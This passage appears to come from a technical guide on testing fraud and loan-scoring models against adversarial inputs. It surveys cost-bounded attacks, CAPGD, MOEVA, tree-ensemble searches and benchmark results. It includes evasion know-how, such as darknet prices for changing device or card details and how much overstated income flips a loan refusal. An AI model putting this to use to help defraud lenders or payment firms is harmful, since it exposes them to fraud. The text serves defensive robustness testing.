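A perturbation budget of a tenth of a standard deviation per column, like that of Zeng and colleagues, would miss these attacks. With the spread of incomes assumed earlier, a test attack could add at most £1,500 to income. If average balances have a standard deviation of £2,000, it could add at most £200 to the balance. Together these changes lower the log-odds by 0.11, less than half the reduction the applicant needs. The refusal would pass the test, even though the applicant could reverse it with a free lie.

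Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose measuring the budget in money instead. In their view, the cost of a change limits an attacker more than any need to keep it small. They define two types of attacker:

- A cost-bounded attacker looks for a valid record *x′* that changes the model's decision and costs no more than a fixed budget: *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε. The cost *c* is the sum of the prices of the individual changes, and raising a value can have a different price from lowering it.
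- A utility-bounded attacker wants a profit of at least τ. The condition is *g* − *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ τ, where *g* is the gain from a successful attack.

If the attacker cannot change the gain, the profit condition sets a separate budget of *g* − τ for each case. A thief who wants at least $50 of profit would spend up to $150 to get a $200 payment approved, and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 payment. A single budget for all payments would protect the large ones too little or the small ones too much.

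A price also replaces the yes-or-no entry in a mutability mask. Dyrmishi and colleagues count a feature as immutable if it cannot change, like a date of birth, or if changing it would be prohibitively expensive, but whether a price is prohibitive depends on what the attacker gains. Zeng and colleagues treat credit-bureau records as fixed, whereas Kireev and colleagues let an applicant improve an outside credit score by paying someone with excellent credit to share an account. They assume each deal costs $10,000 and halves the distance to the maximum score of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

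One study tested its approach on about 600,000 online transactions, 300,000 home-loan applications and 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots. For the transactions, it used darknet prices to estimate that changing device would cost an attacker $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and a different type of payment card $20. The attack repeatedly makes the change that moves the model's score most per dollar. With a $10 budget, it succeeded 45% of the time on average across a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. These attacks cost at most $0.30 each, because a new card was over budget. Raising the budget to $30 increased the success rate to 57%.

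The prices and gains need as much scrutiny as the constraints. For the home loans, Kireev and colleagues assume that an attacker pays $1 for every extra dollar of income. At that rate, the invented applicant would pay £5,900 to overstate their income by £5,900, which is unrealistic if the lender never checks. They also count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, and so report average profits of $400,000 to $600,000. That fits a fraudster who will never repay, but an applicant who intends to repay gains much less.

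A company doesn't need to know exactly what each change costs an attacker. A model that withstands attackers who pay the lowest plausible price for each change also withstands those who pay more. But if the company sets its estimates too low, it gives up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody can afford.

### Training against an attacker with a budget

Kireev and colleagues also use the prices in adversarial training, where a model trains on attacked versions of its own examples. Their search for valid altered records can need thousands of predictions per example, which is too slow for training. The training attack can therefore make changes that are impossible in reality, such as moving partway from one card type to another for part of the price. Each step changes the features in the direction that most increases the model's error. If the total price exceeds the attacker's budget, the program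 moves the record to the nearest affordable point. The simplified prices in this attack never exceed the real ones, so its search region includes every valid record within the budget.

The program defends against utility-bounded attackers by giving each example its own budget of *g* − τ, or zero if that is negative. Training then concentrates on the cases where an attacker would gain the most. The method needs gradients, so it works for neural networks and logistic regression but not for boosted trees.

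Kireev and colleagues compared the adversarially trained models with a much simpler defence, which was to remove every feature the attacker could change. This lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3% on the Twitter data, so a more complex defence could hardly do better. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the transactions data and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the home loans data, where it was barely better than guessing. Any company considering adversarial training should make this comparison first.

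Training against a fixed budget worked when the attacker had that budget or less. On the transactions, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the features worked better. On the home loans, training against a fixed budget did little to stop profit-seeking attackers, and one model trained this way raised their profits. Training with a separate budget for each case helped against both types of attacker. On the home loans, the mildest setting of this method assumed that attackers wanted at least $1 million of profit, and it cut their success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Kireev and colleagues recommend training with separate budgets when a company does not know what its attackers want.

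The results depend on the company's estimates of the attacker's aims, prices and gains, which may be wrong. When the researchers let attackers change the transaction amount, and with it the gain, training still helped, but stricter settings no longer reliably gave better protection. They also avoided features that depend on one another, so their experiments do not show how prices and cross-column constraints work together.

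Later tools have mostly gone back to measuring how far a record moves instead of what the change costs. Ben-Tov and colleagues object that someone has to set prices by hand for each new field of use. Their tool, CaFA, limits each numerical change to a thirtieth of the column's range and tries to change as few columns as possible. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, by He and colleagues, presents a tool that gives less weight to attacks that move a record too far, with a limit based on the number of categories and the median of each numerical column. It checks that categories are valid but not that columns agree with one another. Zeng and colleagues combine a mask with cross-column constraints, but they describe their budget as a stress test and leave monetary budgets to future work. For now, a company that wants to test against both prices and constraints has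 to combine them itself.

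## Generating test attacks

The inventory, constraints and budget define which records an attacker could submit. A test attack searches those records for one that changes the model's decision. Finding such a record proves a weakness, but failing to find one may mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor, so a tester has to assess the attack as well as the model.

### Following the gradient

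Most attacks on neural networks build on projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the model's error grows as that feature rises. PGD moves every feature a small step in the direction that increases the error. If the record has then moved further than the budget allows, PGD projects it back by replacing it with the nearest permitted record. It repeats this process a fixed number of times.

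The invented lender's model is simple enough to attack by hand. Suppose the refused applicant is a past case that ended in default, so the model's error grows as its risk estimate falls. The gradient points towards a higher income, a higher balance and fewer missed payments, but the mutability mask blocks the change to missed payments. As calculated earlier, a step that raises income and balance by a tenth of a standard deviation each lowers the log-odds by 0.11. Three steps take the log-odds from −1.15 to −1.48, below the cut-off of −1.39, and the lender approves the loan. If the budget is two-tenths of a standard deviation per column, projection cancels the third step, so the log-odds stay at −1.37 and the lender still refuses the loan.

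The best direction is the same for every applicant with this formula, but in a neural network it varies from record to record, so PGD recalculates the gradient after each step.

PGD ignores the rules that link columns. In their 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues used it to attack a neural network trained on Lending Club loans, starting from loans that borrowers had failed to repay. PGD caused the model to make the wrong decision on 22% of them, but none of the altered records was valid. The researchers then tried repairing the records with a mathematical solver, which found a valid record within the budget for only 2% of the loans. None of those records led to a wrong decision.

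### Keeping the record valid

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) instead deals with the constraints during the attack. Its method, constrained adaptive projected gradient descent (CAPGD), penalizes each broken constraint, repairs the example after each step and adapts the step size to progress.

The penalty is zero if a record obeys the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. A loan record with 12 open accounts but only 10 in total, for instance, has a penalty of 2. For a formula, the penalty is the gap between the recorded value and the correct one. CAPGD tries to maximise

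L(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

Here h(x) is the model's prediction for record x, y is the true outcome, ℓ measures the model's error and each ωᵢ is a constraint. Each step then has two parts:

zₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + ηₖ∇L(xₖ))

xₖ₊₁ = R(P(xₖ + α(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + (1 − α)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)))

- xₖ is the record after k steps. CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
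- ∇L(xₖ) is the gradient of L at that record, and ηₖ is the step size.
- P projects a record back to within a distance ε of the original.
- zₖ₊₁ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach.
- α, set to 0.75, combines three-quarters of the new move with a quarter of the previous one, which gives the search some momentum.
- R is the repair.

Take a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months. Its instalment is

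10,000 × 0.01 × 1.01³⁶ / (1.01³⁶ − 1) = $332.14

Suppose a step lowers the loan to $9,000 but leaves the instalment unchanged. The formula now gives $298.93, so the recorded instalment is $33.21 too high and the record is invalid. The repair replaces the instalment with $298.93, and the attack uses this smaller value when it computes the next gradient. A repair made only at the end could undo the attack's progress with no steps left to recover it. Zeng and colleagues repair instalments in the same way.

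Repair only works on a column that a formula determines. CAPGD penalises a broken inequality but does not repair it, so an attack can still end with too many open accounts. Repair also comes after projection, so it can push a record back over the budget. An attack therefore counts as successful only if a final check shows that the record is valid, within the budget and misclassified. In Simonetto and colleagues' tests, removing the repair weakened CAPGD only on the loan data. One network, TabNet, correctly classified 30% of the attacked loan cases without the repair and 6% with it.

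The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves it if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps increased L, or if the step size was not cut at the last checkpoint and the best value of L has not improved since. An older version, CPGD, shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule. Over the ten steps allowed in the 2024 comparison, each scheduled step is a tenth as long as the one before. If the actual steps follow the schedule, all ten together cover only a ninth of the budget. CPGD fooled none of the five networks trained on loans in this comparison, though in 2021, with 1,000 steps, it had succeeded on 10% of loans.

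### MOEVA and CAA

MOEVA, from the 2021 paper, is a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines, alters and selects candidate records. It has three aims, which are to move the model's score past the cut-off, keep the change small and reduce the total penalty to zero. It starts with many copies of the original record, which is valid, and then repeats three operations:

1. It creates new records by taking a run of columns from one existing record and the rest from another.
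2. It randomly alters some of the columns that the attacker can change.
3. It selects the records to keep. One record beats another only if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one.

Suppose one valid candidate has an estimated 22% chance of default after a small change, and another has 19% after a larger one. Neither is better on both measures, so MOEVA can keep both and combine them later.

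MOEVA needs the model's scores but not its gradient. On the 2021 loan network, it succeeded in 97% of cases. But it requires a lot of computation. With the 2024 settings, each case takes 100 generations of 100 new records, or about 10,000 predictions.

The constrained adaptive attack, CAA, saves time by running CAPGD on every case and MOEVA only on the cases that remain. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on five types of neural network designed for tables. The results for loans show the percentage of defaulting borrowers that each network still identified, and the running time in seconds:

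| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 124 | 83 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 50 | 10 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 49 | 13 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60 | 57 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68 | 23 |

A tester who ran only MOEVA would have overestimated VIME's robustness tenfold, and one who ran only CAPGD would have made a similar mistake about TabTransformer. On network traffic with 360 constraints, CAPGD failed in every case and all of CAA's successes came from MOEVA. Simonetto and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the penalties for so many constraints pull the gradient in conflicting directions.

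### Why trees need other attacks

The score of a boosted-tree model changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. A gradient attack on XGBoost will therefore make the model look perfectly robust, whatever its weaknesses, and Zeng and colleagues do not count such results as evidence.

Random search is one replacement. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) repeatedly makes a random change that uses almost the whole budget and keeps it if the model's score moves in the attacker's favour. The attack was designed for photographs, so it alters square patches of neighbouring pixels, to which image networks are especially sensitive. Columns in a table have no natural neighbours, so only the random search is useful there. Zeng and colleagues found that the attack took 4 to 21 times as long on XGBoost as on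 a neural network. They did not build domain constraints into it, so their tests on trees don't measure how well an attacker would do when looking only for valid records.

HopSkipJump needs only the model's decisions. It starts from a record that gets the decision the attacker wants and moves it towards the original, stopping just before the decision changes back. It then tries many small random changes to estimate which direction will bring the record closer to the original. Each decision reveals little, so the attack needs many queries. Zeng and colleagues completed only some of their planned runs because of the computation required.

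A tester who can see a model's trees can use their split points to choose which values to test. If a model splits income only at £25,000 and £32,000, three incomes, one from each range, are enough to test every effect of that column. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) uses this property in a fast attack that repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score most.

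Changing one feature at a time can miss an attack, however. Suppose the lender switches to boosted trees, and that for one applicant all the trees but one add up to log-odds of −1.0. The last tree has three end points:

- Income below £32,000 adds 0.3.
- Income of at least £32,000 with a balance below £1,500 also adds 0.3.
- Income of at least £32,000 with a balance of at least £1,500 subtracts 0.5.

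With an income of £30,000 and a balance of £1,000, the applicant has log-odds of default of −0.7, and the lender refuses the loan. Raising either figure alone changes nothing, so a search that keeps only improvements gets stuck. Raising both lowers the log-odds to −1.5, an 18% chance of default, and the lender approves.

### Exact search

Kantchelian and colleagues also showed how to find the smallest successful change for certain, by translating the trees into a mixed-integer program. This is a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the tree above, let p₁ be 1 if income is below £32,000 and 0 otherwise, and let p₂ do the same for a balance below £1,500. Let l₁, l₂ and l₃ stand for the three end points, with a 1 for the one that the record reaches. The conditions are:

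l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1

l₁ = p₁ and l₂ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₃

−1.0 + 0.3l₁ + 0.3l₂ − 0.5l₃ ≤ −1.39

The first line makes the record reach exactly one end point, the second makes that end point agree with the splits, and the third requires approval. Only l₃ = 1 satisfies the third line, which forces p₁ and p₂ to be 0. The solver then finds the smallest change that produces those values, an extra £2,000 of income and £500 of balance.

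If the solver proves that no solution exists within the budget, then no attack within that budget can succeed. This proof, called a certificate, can take a long time to produce. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They solved it for an ordinary model with 1,000 trees of depth four, trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, but on a hardened version the solver was still searching after a day.

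Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a similar program in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* to look for places where a score jumps one way and back again as a single feature rises slightly. The program handled most models of up to 1,000 trees and depth eight within about an hour and a half. Finding these jumps is a different problem from evasion, but the result gives an idea of how large a model exact methods can now handle.

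Domain constraints fit into the program if they are linear. The instalment formula is not linear when the rate and term can change. If the tester fixes them at 1% and 36 months, the instalment is 0.0332 times the loan, which the solver can handle.

### A certificate for intrusion detection

Tree-based models did remarkably well in a recent exact search. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tests a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, and an XGBoost model, both trained to detect attacks in network traffic. Zaro set each model's cut-off to give false alarms on 1% of harmless connections. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly those that describe what the attacker's own computer sends and when. With ε at 0.2, a typical changeable feature could almost double.

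Zaro ran the exact search on up to 200 connections per type of attack in each of five runs. The search certified that the random forest would still detect at least 99.8% of the altered attacks and XGBoost 100.0%, after rounding. With ε at 0.5, enough to multiply a typical feature by five, these minimums were 98.8% and 99.3%.

The search enforced only some of the domain constraints. For example, it did not require bytes per second to equal total bytes divided by duration. The certificates still hold, because a search that covers all possible records and some impossible ones still rules out every possible attack. However, some of the 55 evasions the solver found may be impossible in practice.

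Zaro had expected the trees to be easier to fool. He suggests they were harder to fool because many of their splits use features the attacker cannot change, though he did not test this. Fraud models may not do as well. For example, a lender's model that relies heavily on stated income would lack that protection.

Fraud and default are also harder to distinguish from honest cases. Zaro's models detected almost every unaltered attack, which suggests that few were close to the cut-off. The loan models in Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 experiments had an AUC of only 0.72, so many defaulters looked much like good borrowers. A small change may be enough to reverse the decision in such cases. MOEVA fooled a random forest there on 42% of loans but on only 5% of connections from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), even though the botnet attack had a larger budget and ten times as many generations.

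The certificates also don't cover new kinds of attack. When Zaro left one type of attack out of the training data, the random forest detected 76% of those attacks on average and XGBoost only 40%. Similarly, a fraud model could detect every altered version of last year's frauds and still miss a new scheme.

### Transfer attacks

A tester who can't query a model freely can instead prepare the attack on a substitute. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried this on 284,807 card payments made in Europe over two days in 2013, 492 of them fraudulent. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the payments and attacked the frauds it caught among the rest. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step that moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the model's error. With ε at 2.2, the share of frauds the regression detected fell from 92% to 56%.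 They then gave 36 altered records that had evaded the regression to a random forest trained on the same data, which classified 34 of them as legitimate.

That is a transfer rate of 94%, but only among frauds that had already evaded the regression. The test data contained about 98 frauds, so the attack got roughly a third of them past the forest. A real attacker would also be unlikely to have the card issuer's training data.

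To protect cardholders, the dataset replaces 28 of its 30 features with anonymous mixtures of the original ones. The attack shifted all 28 by 2.2 without any domain constraints, and nobody can tell from the mixtures whether a real payment could produce such a record. Fok and colleagues also did not test random shifts of the same size. Any shift that large might have made the forest miss the fraud, in which case the regression's gradient contributed little.

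In Zaro's study, attacks transferred from a separate neural network had almost no effect on the tree models, even with ε at 0.5. Against one of his neural detectors, the transferred attack reduced detection to 76%, while the same method with full access reduced it to 22%. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, since an attack prepared on a better substitute model may succeed. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports that foundation models are convenient substitutes for attacking random forests and XGBoost because they need little training data.

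### Choosing a test

A company testing its own model should use its full access to check the worst case. The other rows in the table are mainly for testing models bought from a supplier or estimating what an outsider could achieve.

| Model | Access | Test | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network or logistic regression | Full | CAA | Seconds to about three minutes in the published tests |
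| Boosted trees or random forest | Full | MOEVA or a search over the splits, then exact search | Minutes to hours, and exact search may not finish |
| Any, including a mixture of trees and networks | Scores | MOEVA, or Square Attack with constraints added | Up to about 10,000 predictions per case |
| Any | Decisions only | HopSkipJump on a sample of cases | Often too long for a full test |
| Any | No free queries | Transfer from a substitute | Mostly the time to train the substitute |

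CAA's order of work also suits trees, with a fast search first and then an exact search on only the cases where the fast one finds no attack. If the solver runs out of time on a case, the tester should report it as undecided, as Zaro did, and not count it as robust.

### Signs that an attack is too weak

The simplest check is to let the attack run longer. In the 2021 experiments, MOEVA fooled a neural network on 13% of botnet connections after 100 generations, 99% after 500 and all of them after 1,000. A tester who stopped at 100 generations would have called the network robust. It is worth adding steps until the success rate levels off.

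A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, because it allows every change that a smaller one does. Yet when Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget ε from 1 to 5 on the loan data, the share of cases that STG judged correctly under CAA rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The model had not changed, so CAA's search must have done worse in the larger space.

A success rate that stops rising well short of 100% can also be a sign that the attack isn't working properly. Fok and colleagues found that detection stayed at 56% however far they raised ε above 2.2, and suggested that larger changes might no longer affect the classification. That is hard to reconcile with a logistic regression, where every further step in the right direction lowers the fraud score. Rounding may be the cause. If the predicted probability of fraud is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, the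 calculated gradient is zero and the attack leaves the record unchanged at any ε.

An attack with more access to a model should do at least as well as one with less. In Zaro's study, however, a search that used only scores fooled both neural detectors more often than ten steps of PGD with full access, though on a smaller sample, so PGD evidently missed some changes that would have worked. Similarly, in Zeng and colleagues' card-payment tests, Square Attack, which uses scores, changed almost none of XGBoost's decisions, while HopSkipJump, which uses only decisions, ruined its ranking of frauds. But HopSkipJump has no fixed limit on how far it can change a record, so it may have made larger changes.

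Some attacks can't make changes that an applicant could easily make, such as switching a loan's purpose. The 2021 loan experiments scaled every column to between 0 and 1 and set ε, the limit on the distance an attack could move a record, at 0.2. Switching the purpose changes two one-hot columns by 1 each, a distance of 1.41. Zeng and colleagues allowed a change of at most 0.1 per column, which also rules out switching categories. Their repair step picks the category with the highest value, and after such small changes that is always the original one. A tester should try these switches separately.

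An attack that produces almost no valid records is also a poor test of the model, particularly if the score counts each invalid record as a correct decision. If random changes of the same size work just as well as the attack, its search adds nothing.

It also helps to try the attack on a model with a known weakness. The invented lender's original formula is suitable because we can work out by hand that £5,900 of extra stated income is enough to get the loan. An attack that is allowed to make that change but fails to find it is not ready for the real model.

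## Measuring robustness and reading the results

Once an attack has passed these checks, the tester runs it on the real model and summarizes the results from thousands of altered records in a few numbers. The choice of measure and the treatment of invalid records affect those numbers, sometimes more than the model does.

### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

When fraud is rare, a model can be highly accurate without catching any of it, as the card issuer's example showed. Accuracy also barely falls under attack. In the European card data that Fok and colleagues used, about 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so an attack that hid every fraud from a perfect model would lower its accuracy by only about 0.17 percentage points.

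Two other measures focus on the rare cases. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. Lowering the cut-off catches more frauds but usually flags more legitimate payments too, so recall rises while precision tends to fall. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off, and PR-AUC is the area under the curve.

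Suppose a model ranks ten payments from most to least suspicious, and the two frauds among them come first and fourth. Catching the first fraud means flagging one payment, with a precision of 1. Catching both means flagging four, with a precision of 2/4. PR-AUC is roughly the average of these, 0.75. If the thief behind the top-ranked payment alters it so that it drops to last place, the other fraud moves up to third. The precisions become 1/3 and 2/10, and PR-AUC falls to 0.27.

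PR-AUC has no fixed pass mark. In a large test set, a random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of positive cases, so a score of 0.20 is no better than chance if 20% of borrowers default, but far better if 0.17% of payments are fraudulent. The worst possible ranking, with every fraud at the bottom, has a score a little over half that of a random one. PR-AUC also covers every cut-off, but a company uses only one, so a tester should also report the share of frauds caught at that cut-off.

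### Counting attacks that could really happen

A fall in PR-AUC doesn't show whether anyone could submit the altered records. Zeng and colleagues therefore also count feasible-flipped examples, the altered records that change the model's decision and obey every domain constraint. Their filtered success rate is the share of changed decisions that come from valid records:

filtered success rate = feasible-flipped examples / all flipped examples

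Suppose an attack alters 100 loan records and changes the decision on 40 of them, but only 10 of those 40 altered records are valid. The feasible-flipped count is 10 and the filtered success rate is 25%, although the attacker succeeded on only 10% of the loans. A second attack on the same 100 records changes four decisions, all with valid records. Its filtered success rate is 100%, even though it is much weaker than the first. Comparing attacks therefore requires the feasible-flipped count and the number of records attacked, not just the rate.

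The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a success. The definition of a flip includes changes in either direction, so an attack that corrects one of the model's mistakes counts as a success. He and colleagues instead report the share of altered records that the model misclassifies. As printed, their formula includes records that the model already got wrong. One of their models, a logistic regression on particle-physics data, was right only 64% of the time, so it would show a 36% "attack success rate" without any attack. A lender can avoid both problems by counting only applicants whom the model refused before the attack and approved after it.

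### The same attack under four protocols

Zeng and colleagues built the FraudBench benchmark to measure how much the results depend on how constraints are handled. It covers a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression. *TabularBench*, an earlier benchmark for tables, covers only neural networks.

The benchmark uses four public datasets. To save computing time, the researchers kept a tenth of each and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves few frauds in some of the tests:

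| Dataset | Cases | Share positive (score of random ranking) | Positives in the test, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, European card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% (0.002) | 10 |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% (0.035) | 410 |
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% (0.20) | 5,400 |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% (0.006) | 150 |

The main experiment attacks the neural network with CAPGD under four protocols, with the same budget each time:

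- Unconstrained: the attack ignores the domain constraints, and every altered record counts.
- Filtered: the attack is the same, but the tester removes invalid records afterwards.
- Repaired: the program repairs the record after each step of the attack. On the loans it recalculates the instalment, and on the other data it restores valid categories.
- Repaired and masked: the attack can also change only the columns that a mutability mask allows.

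The table gives the number of feasible-flipped examples, averaged over three runs, with PR-AUC in brackets.

| Dataset | No attack | Unconstrained | Filtered | Repaired | Repaired and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | (0.308) | 3.7 (0.105) | 3.7 (0.306) | 2,071.0 (0.105) | 2,832.3 (0.105) |
| IEEE-CIS | (0.433) | 0 (0.075) | 0 (0.433) | 93.7 (0.079) | 4.3 (0.412) |
| Sparkov | (0.626) | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.626) | 17.0 (0.440) | 13.0 (0.501) |
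| CCFD | (0.683) | 0 (0.598) | 0 (0.598) | – | – |

A tester who filtered impossible records out of the loan results would find fewer than four successful attacks and might conclude that the model was safe. An attacker who keeps records valid from the start finds over 700 times as many. The unconstrained attack changed thousands of decisions, but nearly always with impossible records, because its search did not favour possible ones. Filtering therefore measures how often an unconstrained attack happens to produce a valid record.

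The PR-AUC after filtering is even less informative. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it equals the score with no attack. According to the paper, this protocol scores only valid altered records, but those two datasets had none. The matching scores suggest that the program restored the original records, in which case the filtered score measures only how the model performs without an attack.

CCFD serves as a control, since its anonymised columns have no known rules to enforce.

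### Why the mask works in opposite directions

Adding the mask increased the number of valid attacks on the loan data by a third but nearly eliminated them on IEEE-CIS. Dividing each count by its filtered success rate gives the total number of changed decisions, valid or not, which explains the difference.

| Dataset | Protocol | Changed decisions | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Repaired | about 2,830 | 73% |
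| Lending Club | Repaired and masked | about 2,830 | 100% |
| IEEE-CIS | Repaired | about 198 | 47% |
| IEEE-CIS | Repaired and masked | about 4 | 100% |

On the loan data, the masked attack changed as many decisions as the unmasked one, using only the columns that borrowers control, and it produced no invalid records. The unmasked attack probably produced them because the repair fixes only the instalment, so the attack can still raise a borrower's number of open accounts above their total number of accounts. The mask prevents this by freezing the credit bureau's columns.

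On IEEE-CIS, the attack became almost ineffective because the model gets most of its information from columns that the mask freezes. Zeng and colleagues conclude that validity and the attacker's capability are separate questions, and that the danger depends on how much the columns an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on.

The reassuring result on IEEE-CIS depends on whether the mask, which the researchers call conservative, freezes the right columns. If a fraudster can influence a frozen column indirectly, for example by making more purchases to raise a card's average payment, the true count could be well above four.

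### Reading the scores critically

Percentage drops in score are misleading when the lowest possible score differs so much between datasets. Zeng and colleagues report that the unconstrained attack cut the loan model's score by 65.9%, compared with 82.6% on IEEE-CIS and 99.1% on Sparkov. But the attack did almost as much damage to the loan model as any attack could. That model was already weak, scoring 0.308 with no attack when random ranking would have scored 0.20, and the worst possible ranking of the loans would score about 0.11. On IEEE-CIS, where the percentage drop was larger, the attacked model still scored twice as well as random ranking.

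A score far below random means that the model now ranks most defaulters as safer than most borrowers who repay. The attack is partly unrealistic, because the published procedure pushes the model towards error on any test case, including by making borrowers who repaid look riskier. No applicant would do this, so a lender's own test should alter only the records of people who gain from the change.

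The paper reports 2,832 feasible-flipped examples but not the number of cases attacked. If the attack ran on all of the roughly 26,800 test loans, those examples make up about 11% of them.

Three runs are also too few for small differences to mean much. The paper reports the standard deviation across runs. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. CCFD's attacked score of 0.598 has a standard deviation of 0.262, so its interval would cover every possible score. Such wide variation is unsurprising because the test contains about ten frauds.

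The attack budget is measured in standard deviations, not money. Testing a single budget can't show how quickly a model gets worse as attackers make larger changes. He and colleagues test eight budgets, from no change to the full range of a column, and also test random noise for comparison.

### How the protocol reverses the ranking of models

CAPGD can't attack XGBoost, so Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, which needs only a model's output scores, to compare the three models. The table lists the models from best to worst by PR-AUC.

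| Dataset | Unconstrained | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Neural network 0.109, ensemble 0.063, XGBoost 0.037 | XGBoost 0.548, ensemble 0.516, neural network 0.432 |
| Lending Club | XGBoost 0.179, ensemble 0.139, neural network 0.121 | Ensemble 0.367, XGBoost 0.360, neural network 0.305 |
| Sparkov | XGBoost 0.109, ensemble 0.074, neural network 0.003 | XGBoost 0.678, neural network 0.625, ensemble 0.507 |
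| CCFD | XGBoost 0.774, ensemble 0.728, neural network 0.651 | The same |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering reverses the models' ranking. A payments company would choose the neural network based on the first column but XGBoost based on the second.

Neither column is a good basis for choosing a model. The first includes impossible records, and on the loans even the best model does worse than random ranking. The second probably ranks the models by their ordinary performance, because after filtering, the neural network's scores on the first three datasets are within 0.003 of its scores with no attack. The company needs to know how the three models compare when the attack obeys the constraints, but the benchmark ran Square Attack only under these two protocols, so it doesn't show this.

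### Results for the defences

Zeng and colleagues tested two defences for the neural network: adversarial training on records altered by CAPGD, and clipping, which pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. They also included the ensemble in the comparison. The table shows PR-AUC under the repaired and masked protocol, except on CCFD, where the attack was unconstrained.

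| Dataset | Random ranking | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.035 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.006 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.002 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with constraints, but only the gain on the loan data is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On that data, the defended model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model scored without an attack, which may be because training on altered records reduced overfitting. The model was tested against the same attack it had trained on, so a different attack might do more damage. Zeng and colleagues leave a comparison with MOEVA and CAA to future work.

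Clipping had little chance of working because the attack moves a value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so the altered values rarely come near the limit of three standard deviations. Clipping mostly changes genuine but unusual values, such as very large payments, and these may be the best evidence of fraud. This would explain why the score fell on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

The ensemble apparently failed on all three datasets with constraints, but these figures need checking. The paper lists the masked protocol only for CAPGD, which needs a gradient that XGBoost doesn't have, and it doesn't explain how the researchers attacked an ensemble containing XGBoost. On IEEE-CIS, the ensemble scored 0.030, lower than its 0.063 against an unconstrained Square Attack, even though the mask should have given the attacker far fewer options. The code is public, so anyone considering rejecting ensembles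 on this evidence can check how the test was run.

### When the model predicts a number

A model that forecasts demand or a price has no cut-off, so the tester has to decide how wrong a forecast must be to count as a failure. One way is to set a margin around the forecast and count a failure when the actual value falls outside it. Suppose a shop's model forecasts sales of 200 units, give or take 30, and actual sales are 215. If an attacker alters the inputs so that the forecast drops to 180, the range becomes 150 to 210 and the model has failed.

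Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, estimate how often this can happen with support vector regression, which fits a line or curve with a band around it. For a straight line, the band contains every outcome *y* that satisfies

|y − (w·u + b)| ≤ γ

where *u* holds the features, *w* and *b* define the line, and γ is the margin. The adversarial risk is the chance that at least one permitted change to a new case puts it outside the band.

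The method needs no separate test data. It counts the training cases that some permitted change would move outside the band, plus any others that touch the band's edge in training and so help determine its position. Dividing this count by the number of training cases gives a rough estimate of the risk, and a theorem gives upper and lower limits on the risk.

Campi and colleagues tried this on flight data from a NASA scale-model aircraft, treating differences between flights as attacks. The count was 108 out of 1,350 training cases, or 8%, and by the theorem, the risk was between 4.8% and 12.0%. They then trained a second model on altered copies of the data. Its band was 18% wider, but the upper limit on its risk was 2.9%. The shop would face the same trade-off, since a wider margin fails less often but is less useful for deciding how much to order.

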